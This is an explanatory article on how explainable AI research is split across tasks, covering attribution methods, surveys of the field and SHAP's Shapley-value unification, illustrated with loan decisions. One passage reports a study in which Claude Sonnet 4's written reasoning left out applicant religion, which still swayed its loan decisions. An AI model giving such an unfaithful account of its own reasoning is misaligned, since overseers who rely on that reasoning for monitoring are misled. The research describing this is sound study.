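# Fragmentation of explainable AI research across separate explanatory tasks

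## Explanation methods and the questions they answer

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research on methods for helping people understand how an AI system behaves and why it gives its outputs. The field exists because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. They choose a training procedure and supply examples, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions or far more, until its outputs fit the examples. An engineer can look up any of those numbers and still not know why the model approved one person and refused another. Some researchers call the same work interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two terms interchangeably, while others draw fine distinctions between them. XAI in the broad sense covers both.

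Most XAI methods serve a single explanatory task, meaning one specific thing to explain for some purpose. People who survey the field have long complained that these methods remain isolated from each other. This is usually called fragmentation, a division of research that makes it hard to compare or combine results across tasks, methods or communities. How much it matters depends on what the methods have in common, and they can answer very different questions even about a single decision.

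### One refused loan

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review article, gives the example of Alice, who applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank turns her down, largely because of the output of a model that uses her income, credit score, education and age. Alice wants to know why the bank refused and what she can do differently to get approved next time. Telling her that her credit score was too low explains the refusal but not what she should do about it.

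Lending is a common test case in XAI, partly because it is regulated. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that financial firms must explain clearly why they denied an application. Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders choose their reasons from nine standard codes, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other". In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave real refused applications to four language models and had each model make its own decision and choose its own codes. The models' codes matched the lenders' poorly. A lender and a model can refuse the same person for different reasons, so the model's reasons can't be inferred from the lender's.

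The question also depends on who is asking. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes three hypothetical people with different questions about one lending model. A loan officer wants to check a recommendation, perhaps by looking at similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know a few things he could change. A bank executive cares little about individual cases and wants some assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in general. Arya and colleagues built a software toolkit of eight explanation methods and match each person to a different one.

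### Six families of method

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to the model's output. For Alice, the scores might show that her credit score pushed the output strongly towards refusal, her income pushed it less strongly in the same direction, and her education pushed it slightly the other way. The simplest way to get such scores is to change or remove one input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. LIME and SHAP are two popular feature attribution methods. For images, the features are usually pixels, and researchers show the scores as a heat map, known as a saliency map.

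Data attribution scores each training example, here a past loan, by its effect on the model's behaviour. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question as how a prediction would change if a particular example were altered or removed. The direct test is to remove one loan, retrain the model and check its new prediction for Alice, then repeat this for every other loan, which is usually impractical with a large dataset. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight in training. The loan officer's similar past applicants are not necessarily the influential ones, since a past applicant can closely resemble Alice and have had almost no effect on the model.

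A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the standard example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but it can help to offer several. Alice might get her mortgage with another $10,000 of income or with a new master's degree, and one of these may suit her much better. Her age could have a high attribution score and still be useless as advice, because she can't change it. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, and they stress that this doesn't require describing the model's internal logic.

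Concept-based explanations account for an output using concepts that people would recognise and that researchers have located in the model's internal activity. This adds little for a model that reads four separate facts about Alice, because income is already a concept. It is more useful if the model reads her application as free text, where a concept like "unstable employment" may not be a separate input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a chosen concept in the model's activity. They can also build the model so that its computation has to pass through a fixed list of concepts.

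A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds patterns in a model's internal activity without a predefined list of them. It is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct that activity as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The hope is that each learned feature responds to just one. "Feature" here means a pattern inside the model, whereas in feature attribution it means an input such as income.

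Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal representations and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, for instance by switching a part off, to test cause and effect. Component attribution, a branch of mechanistic interpretability, scores each internal part by its effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong only partly to the field, since researchers use them both to name concepts and to trace computations.

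Asking the mechanistic question can reveal differences that a model's decisions don't show. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested several language models on mortgage decisions, while acknowledging that such models are not standard tools for judging credit on their own. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was one Americans associate with Black or with White people. Google's Gemma 3 treated the two groups alike, but its internal activity differed between them, and the gap grew from layer to layer. Tripathy and Buckmann then magnified the average difference and added it to the activity in the middle layers while the model was processing an application. Pushing White-associated applications towards the Black-associated pattern could reverse nearly all of the decisions, while the opposite push had much less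 effect. They tried to trace the difference to particular SAE features but could not. A researcher may therefore know that a model represents race, and at which layers that information can change a decision, without being able to identify the parts that carry it.

A final method is to read the step-by-step reasoning that language models often write before they answer (a "chain of thought"). This reasoning can leave out a factor that affects the decision, even though it looks like the explanation Alice wanted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and judge pairs of applications that differed in one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved the other, but its reasoning never cited religion. It described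 the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model favoured minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning as one more output to monitor, not as a true record of the computation.

### One decision or the whole model

Alice's questions all concern her own refusal, so she needs a local explanation, which explains a single output. The bank executive wants a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all applicants. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) recounts how FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked for both in a public challenge to researchers in 2018. FICO supplied a dataset, and entrants had to predict who would default and explain the predictions.

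That challenge also brought out a choice between post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model is trained, and models built so that people can read them directly. Chen and colleagues built a readable model with FICO's data, which covered about 10,000 applications for home equity credit with 23 facts about each. Their model sorts the facts into groups, scores each group and combines the scores into an estimate of risk, and a user can follow the whole calculation on a screen. Their system still adds other explanations. For a given refusal, it shows the factors that weighed most, similar past cases, and a short rule, for example that the model also predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose credit accounts averaged less than 48 months on file.

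Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models wherever feasible. But nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, including large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Post-hoc methods can serve the executive as well as Alice. For example, researchers commonly train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and then read the simpler one.

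### Faithfulness

An imitation, like any of the other explanations, can be wrong about the original model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Claude's two accounts of the debt-to-income ratio were both plausible, and only comparing them revealed that their faithfulness was in doubt.

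Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because people cannot see the model's reasoning. Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model itself. One such test erases the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes, as it should if those inputs mattered. Models that their builders describe as readable need testing too, since their readability is a claim that someone has to check. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to ask for a yes or no answer about faithfulness. An explanation loses something by simplifying, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model and kind of case.

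### Four senses of fragmentation

People who call XAI fragmented may mean any of four situations. The simplest is that several methods address the same question. The bank runs two feature attribution methods on Alice's refusal, and one ranks credit score highest while the other ranks income highest. One of them may be wrong about the model, or both may be right but use different definitions of "contribution". The scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

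Researchers also study the same question separately for different kinds of data. A bank may hold Alice's finances as a table, her payslips as images, her letter as text and her payments as a graph of who paid whom. In each case, someone can ask which part of the input mattered. If separate groups work on each kind of data, one group may run into a problem with text that another has already found with images. Barez and colleagues describe a somewhat similar division in early research on network internals, where language and computer vision researchers asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but people often treated their work as separate.

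Fragmentation can also mean that nobody relates the answers to different questions. Suppose the bank learns three things about the refusal: Alice's credit score counted heavily, a batch of defaults from years ago strongly influenced the model, and one group of neurons affected the output more than any other. Three separate lists of scores do not show whether the old defaults led the model to weigh credit scores as it does, or whether those neurons do the weighing. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly studied attribution to inputs, to training data and to model parts in isolation, though all three assign scores for the same output.

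The remaining sense of fragmentation is a division between research communities. Communities that do not read each other's work can invent the same technique twice under different names, or mean different things by "explanation" without noticing. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues noted such a gap between machine learning researchers, who mostly wanted to debug models and approximate them in a form other researchers could use, and scholars of law and ethics, who wanted to know the logic of a decision to judge whether it was lawful.

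These situations often occur together, but resolving one may not resolve the others. For example, a formula that relates two attribution methods does not make two communities start citing each other, and a joint conference would not help the bank decide which of its two rankings to believe.

### What accumulation would require

For research to accumulate rather than fragment, later studies must be able to start from earlier findings, which requires claims that people can compare. "Credit score mattered most" is hard to compare with other findings because it doesn't specify which applicant Alice is being compared with or which output the method measured. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), on software engineering research, suggests that a claim should name the technique, the measure, the dataset, the size of the effect and the conditions, with the evidence attached. The same pattern would work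 for explanation research.

The field also needs shared tests that an explanation can fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable by experiment, reproducible by others, and useful for predicting what the model will do next.

Later researchers also have to be able to use the result. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes the failure well for machine learning in general: findings do not compose, and later studies cannot easily reuse or contradict them. Being able to contradict a finding is as important as being able to reuse it, and knowledge can accumulate without everyone agreeing. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their mortgage experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and found that the lopsided effect they had seen in Gemma 3 was reversed. Because they used the same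 procedure on both models, the reversal shows that the direction of the effect depends on the model, so researchers should not assume it for a third.

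## What surveys of the field have counted

Several XAI surveys have counted the papers they reviewed, but these counts cover different papers and answer different questions. Most measure something other than fragmentation.

### Disciplines with different aims

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reviewed 226 papers and concluded that scholars from different disciplines work on "fairly independent topics", which makes it hard to pool what they learn. Machine learning researchers mostly design models that people can understand, or methods for explaining models that people can't, and judge the results with numerical measures. Human-computer interaction researchers care more about whether ordinary users understand and trust an explanation, so they run experiments with people. Visual analytics researchers build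 interactive displays for data experts, and psychologists study what people accept as an explanation.

Researchers use "transparent" inconsistently, as they do "interpretability" and "explainability". Some in human-computer interaction treat "transparent" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others object that a system can explain a decision without anyone knowing how information flows through it. These differences affect paper counts, which normally start with a keyword search.

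Mohseni and colleagues started with 40 papers from leading conferences and journals, followed citations to find 80 more, and then added another 80, partly to even out the numbers in their categories. A sample built this way can't show how common each kind of work is, and they did not try to estimate that. They based their conclusion about independent topics on reading the papers, not on a measurement. Citations would test it more directly, since they show whether one group reads another. Mohseni and colleagues mention an earlier survey, by Abdul and colleagues, that mapped citations among fields ranging from privacy and fairness to intelligent agents.

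### Which explanations get studied

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve leading computer science conferences. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, the kind of score that feature attribution produces. Most methods explained single predictions, so in the mortgage example, more of this research could help Alice than the bank executive.

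A later count gives a different order. In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from six meetings of three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. They classed 31% as concept-based explanations, a category that included SAEs, 19% as mechanistic interpretability and 18% as feature attribution. Only 2%, around 14 papers, were about data attribution. A paper could count towards several topics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many SAE papers also counted as mechanistic interpretability. Even with no overlap, more than a quarter of the papers would fall outside all four topics. Some of those may concern counterfactual explanations or the written reasoning of language models, but the survey had no question about either.

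Researchers may well have moved from feature attribution to concepts and model internals after 2020, but these two surveys can't establish that because they selected and sorted papers differently. Nauta and colleagues drew on twelve conferences and sorted methods by the type of explanation they produce. Moshkovitz and colleagues drew on three conferences, included papers that only analyse existing methods, and sorted papers by their main topic. A method that draws a heat map of where the concept "stripes" appears in a photograph could reasonably count as feature importance in one survey and as a concept-based explanation in the other. The two procedures could therefore produce different rankings even if research had not changed.

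Comparisons within one survey are safer. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two successive meetings of each conference. The share on mechanistic interpretability rose from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% (only three papers) to 17% at ICML, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share on feature attribution fell at NeurIPS but hardly changed at the other two. This is reasonable evidence that mechanistic interpretability grew over that year, but much weaker evidence that feature attribution declined.

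### Many new methods, few definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues focused more on how people do this research than on its topics. They found that 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. About 20% emphasised theory, but usually on side issues. In their view, researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what the methods were for, which makes results hard to compare or accumulate.

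Machine learning researchers publish new methods in every area, so without the same count for another area, it is unclear whether 77% is unusual. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that deep learning developed this way, with methods first and theory later. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in its measurably better predictions, and that XAI has nothing comparable. If they are right, the number of methods is less of a problem than the lack of an agreed way to tell which ones are better.

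The survey also found that 74% of the papers claimed to compare their results with existing methods, which counts somewhat against the picture of isolated work. Most authors evidently know at least some of the earlier work. But a new attribution method that is compared with older attribution methods still answers only one question. The survey did not record whether papers related one kind of explanation to another, so it can't show how rare such work is.

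The percentages all depend on the judgment of a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts for "explainable", "explainability", "interpretable" and "interpretability", then had Gemini discard papers that were not mainly about explaining models and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the rest. The questions covered only what a paper claimed, because the researchers did not think a language model could judge whether the claim was sound. Their 56% figure for faithfulness testing, for example, is the share of papers that reported doing it.

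The model gave more than 12,000 answers. To check it, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and each of the 20 questions had an average of just over one checked answer.

Labeling errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly labeled 12% of the papers without a formal definition as having one, it would report about 12% even if no paper had one, slightly more than the 11% it did report. The real error rate on that question may be much lower. The model gave a positive label for data attribution to only a few papers in a hundred, so it does not seem to give positive labels carelessly, but 25 answers are too few to be sure. The percentages are fairly stable across conferences, which makes random error less of a concern,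 but a systematic error on a question would tend to affect every conference.

Many of the surveyed papers also fall outside the target of the criticism. Moshkovitz and colleagues define XAI as post-hoc explanation and treat models built to be readable as separate. Yet the language model classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are readable by design, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. These two figures also seem to come from a larger pool of papers than the rest. For ICML in 2023, they fit a total of 52 papers, while the answers to the other 18 questions fit a total of 38. The overall percentages mix both kinds of work. Someone who builds a readable model may see less need to test whether its explanations are faithful, so the share of post-hoc papers that claim such a test could be higher than the overall 56%.

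As a check, they ran the same procedure on papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language. Most of these papers also proposed new methods (77% at CVPR and 66% at ACL), and formal definitions were even rarer, at 0% and 4%. The percentages appear to come from only 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers, so small differences between the conferences mean little.

### Tests with people

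The surveys disagree most about how often researchers test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure, from by far the largest sample.

| Survey | Papers | Published | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method | 2014–2020 | about 20% |
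| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | about a decade, to 2025 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine learning conferences | 2023–2025 | 11% |
| The same, for CVPR | about 26 | 2025 | 19% |
| The same, for ACL | about 56 | 2025 | 20% |

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, excluding reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract suggested a test with people. Three people scored each paper. They set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported some kind of human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

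Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the result depends heavily on the second search. That search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". It would therefore have missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study", a very common term for such work, and papers that described their participants only in the main text, so the 128 is best read as a minimum.

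Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have been inaccurate, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The other surveys found shares between 11% and 20%, so the error could be more than tenfold. However, those surveys covered selective conferences, and the share in the general literature may be lower. Suh and colleagues also cite two small surveys. One found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. The other found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error.

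The survey's reading of the 237 papers is more reliable than its headline finding, but it also shows that testing was often missing or weak. Nearly half of the papers used the vocabulary of human testing but had not tested their method on anyone. Some of these argued that the method was explainable by design and needed no test, and others only compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. Of the 128 that did run a study, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether the result was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

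Explanations may still describe the models accurately even if few have been tested on people. Nauta and colleagues discuss critics who think user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over those that reflect the network more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that human judgement measures only plausibility. Testing whether an explanation helps people complete a task can show that it is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model.

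Nauta and colleagues also found that one in three of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Readers can't tell a bad explanation from a bad model using such examples. If a heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly revealed that the model relies on the grass. Authors can also pick the examples that suit them. Later researchers have no measured result from these papers to build on.

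### What people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had worked with post-hoc explanation methods. The respondents named 40 methods in six broad classes. Feature attribution was by far the most popular class, used or studied by 24 of the 34, but those 24 mentions covered 16 techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may be legitimate, because people have different tasks. But users still have to choose among many methods with little guidance, and eight respondents said they had not known which one to choose.

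These choices look quite different from the topics of recent papers. Feature attribution was the subject of 18% of the papers but came up in 71% of the respondents' projects. Mechanistic interpretability was the subject of slightly more papers than feature attribution, but only four respondents had used it. Three had used data attribution. Concept-based explanations came up in roughly 30% of both the papers and the projects.

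The two sets of percentages measure slightly different things. Each paper was counted by its primary topic, whereas respondents could tick every method that played a part in a project, which alone would push their figures up. The order is probably more informative than the size of the gaps, and it suggests that people in applied projects still mostly use a kind of method that is no longer the main interest at these conferences. Their reasons for choosing a method may help explain this. About half chose one because it was easy to implement or well documented, and almost as many because it was popular, and new methods are at a disadvantage on both counts. Rigorous research behind the method was a reason for 29%.

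"Practitioners" is a slightly loose term for the respondents, since about 71% worked in academia and only six people worked in industry. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how companies use explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Just over three quarters said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But 15 of the 34 had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct, so some respondents may have been mistaken in thinking that the explanations helped.

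### Findings that conflict

Existing user studies often contradict each other, so more of them would not automatically produce more knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers studies in which AI helps people analyse data and make decisions. Some found that counterfactual explanations increased users' trust, and others found that they only added to users' mental work. The studies also disagreed about automation bias, a tendency to accept an AI system's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when the system is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found evidence of it and four that did not.

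They think much of the conflict comes from differences in the participants and their tasks. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may have accepted the recommendations to save time. All four studies that found no automation bias used people with relevant expertise, on tasks that resembled their real work. If this is right, the studies do not contradict each other, because they describe different people in different situations, and a bank should not assume that its loan officers will behave like online workers.

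A similar difference may explain the conflicting findings on global explanations. These explanations tended to help when users worked with tables of data, where it is hard to see how each variable affects a prediction. Studies that found no benefit mostly involved text, which users could read and judge for themselves.

These explanations are plausible, but Ziadeh and Knoche developed them after seeing the results of a few studies that differed in many ways. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks still found some automation bias, although the evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche also list one of the nine studies twice, their breakdown by participant type adds up to ten, and they give the size of their whole sample as 37 studies in one place and 41 papers in another. One study provides better evidence because it compared experts with online workers directly, and Ziadeh and Knoche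 report that it supports their view.

Original studies rarely report enough to do that sorting well. Only 12 of the 41 papers tested a system on the experts it was meant for. People seem to rely on AI more as the number of variables grows, yet only one study reported how complex its task was. Only one reported how clear-cut its cases were, though users may ignore an explanation when the right decision is obvious from the data. Without those details, a later researcher who finds two opposite results often can't tell whether the explanations worked differently or one group had the harder task.

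## SHAP and the attempt to put six attribution methods under one formula

Mathematics can often explain why two feature attribution methods disagree about one prediction, as with the bank's two rankings for Alice. The best-known attempt to relate such methods is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods produce explanations of the same form, and proved that only one set of scores within this form has three properties they considered desirable.

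### The shared form

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model that imitates the large one around a single input. The small model has one switch per feature, set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and it adds up a score for every switch that is on:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here M is the number of features, zᵢ is the switch for feature i, φᵢ is that feature's score, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent. Suppose the bank's model gives Alice an 80% chance of default, and would give 20% without any information about her. An additive explanation might start at 20%, add 40 points for her credit score and 25 for her income, subtract 5 for her education, and add nothing for her age.

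To produce such scores, LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. Switching off a feature means deleting a word from a text or replacing a patch of an image with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

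DeepLIFT works only on neural networks. The user picks an uninformative reference input, and DeepLIFT compares the network's output for that reference with its output for the actual input. It then traces the difference back through the layers and divides all of it among the input features. The output for the reference is φ₀. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output to the inputs, and Lundberg and Lee treat it as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activity fixed at zero.

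The other three methods already used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Shapley regression values require training a separate model on every possible subset of the features to measure how much a feature adds to each subset. Shapley sampling values instead use the original model, fill in absent features with values from the training data, and try only a sample of the subsets. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling procedure.

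All six methods give a starting value and one number per feature, but this common form unifies them only fairly weakly, because they can still give different numbers for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee needed a further argument to choose between them.

### Three properties and one solution

The first property, local accuracy, requires the starting value and the scores to add up to the model's output. In the example above, they must add up to 80 for Alice. Missingness, which all six methods already met, requires a feature absent from the original input to score zero. Under consistency, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as it did before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

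Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, are the only additive scores with all three properties. One of Lundberg and Lee's examples shows how they work. Three men take a quiz and win one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The first gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. If the men join one at a time, each man's share is the amount by which he raises the prize, averaged over all possible orders. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, so he gets $3. The second man gets $2 and the third gets nothing.

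The same calculation for features is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S.

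Lundberg and Lee's proof adapts a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young. Shapley's original argument used slightly different axioms, but it helps explain why such axioms leave so little freedom in choosing the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. In a game that pays $1 only if every member of a certain group takes part, outsiders add nothing, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they share the dollar equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this one. If the scores for a sum of games must equal the sum of their scores, these simple games determine the scores for every other game.

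This result had practical uses. LIME, with its usual settings, breaks local accuracy or consistency, because its designers chose the weights for its altered copies by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. If s of the M features are present in a copy, its weight is:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

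C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With Alice's four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has weight 1/8. The copies with all or none of the features have infinite weight, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly in those two cases. The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and the 23 features in FICO's lending data have more than eight million subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of them, and in Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees it needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy.

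Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with the judgement of paid online workers. In one study, 52 people divided the quiz winnings. In another, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1. They reported that people agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. These studies are now mostly of historical interest. They measured whether the scores matched people's sense of a fair division, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Both games were simple enough for the participants to understand completely, and "absent" had an obvious meaning in each, either a man who did not play or a symptom the patient did not have.

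### What an absent feature means

A mortgage model has no such obvious case. It can't run without a number for Alice's income, so somebody has to decide what to put there when income is "absent". Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies only after that decision has fixed the value function. It then determines a single set of scores for that function.

A small example shows how much this matters. A model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs f = x₁, ignoring x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

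One option is to draw absent features independently of the known ones. If only x₂ is known, x₁ is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 0.5. The other option is to condition on the known features, averaging only over cases that match them. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the output is 1.

| | Drawn independently | Conditioned on known features |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
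| Output with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score for x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

With two features, there are two orders to average. Under independent draws, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing in either position. Under conditioning, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. Both pairs of scores satisfy the Shapley formula, and both add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the starting value.

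Independent draws show which inputs the model uses, while conditioning shows which inputs carry information about the output. Independent draws are more useful if Alice wants to change the outcome, since changing x₂ alone would do nothing. But suppose x₂ records an applicant's ethnic group and x₁ is a fact that matches it perfectly. Independent draws would give ethnic group a score of zero because the model doesn't use it, while conditioning would reveal that the model's decisions correlate with ethnic group.

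Each option also has drawbacks. Independent draws create inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data, and a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Conditioning avoids such inputs, but it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and it gives credit to features that the model does not use. Researchers still disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent draws for almost every purpose because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for risk management because independent draws rely on cases that never arise.

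SHAP's published definition and its software fall on different sides of this dispute. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning, then assumed that features were independent to make the calculation manageable. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that SHAP's software draws absent features independently by default. In the copied-feature example, the published definition gives 0.25 and 0.25, while the default calculation gives 0.5 and 0, so readers who are told only that a study used SHAP cannot tell which question it answered.

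Instead of averaging, some methods replace absent features with the values from one fixed reference input, or baseline. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, again with the input (1, 1). They use integrated gradients, which moves gradually from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

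The route from the baseline to the input also affects the attributions, even if the baseline stays at (0, 0). Integrated gradients normally follow a straight line. If x₁ instead moves all the way to 1 before x₂ starts to move, the output stays at 0 while x₁ moves and rises to 1 while x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues, two of whom had created SHAP, later proposed a broader framework covering 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it. It describes each method by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. Occlusion, an early method for images, sets a patch to zero, measures the change in one prediction, and repeats this for each patch separately. A permutation test shuffles one feature across the whole dataset and measures how much the model's errors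 increase. SHAP averages over possible values of the removed features, measures the change in one prediction, and summarises the effects with Shapley values.

This account brings together methods that explain one prediction and methods that explain a whole model, whether they score features or only select the important ones. It also separates choices that are often unclear from a method's name. In the copied-feature example, suppose a researcher removes features one at a time by conditioning, instead of averaging over orders. Removing x₁ changes nothing, because its value can still be inferred from x₂, and removing x₂ changes nothing either. Both features score zero, although x₁ alone determines the output.

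The broader account's 26 methods don't include two of the original six, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, because these pass scores back through a network instead of removing inputs. Some of the 26 also fit imperfectly. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring part of an image leaves some information about it behind, and that LIME's replacement values for tabular data depend on the original value, so neither procedure removes a feature completely.

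*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter paper on the same framework, calls it remarkable that so many researchers developed methods based on feature removal somewhat independently. They had also described the step differently, as deleting information, ignoring features or using neutral values. This is fairly direct evidence of fragmentation, because researchers had been working on variants of one procedure without a common description of it. It also suggests that the methods already had common ground.

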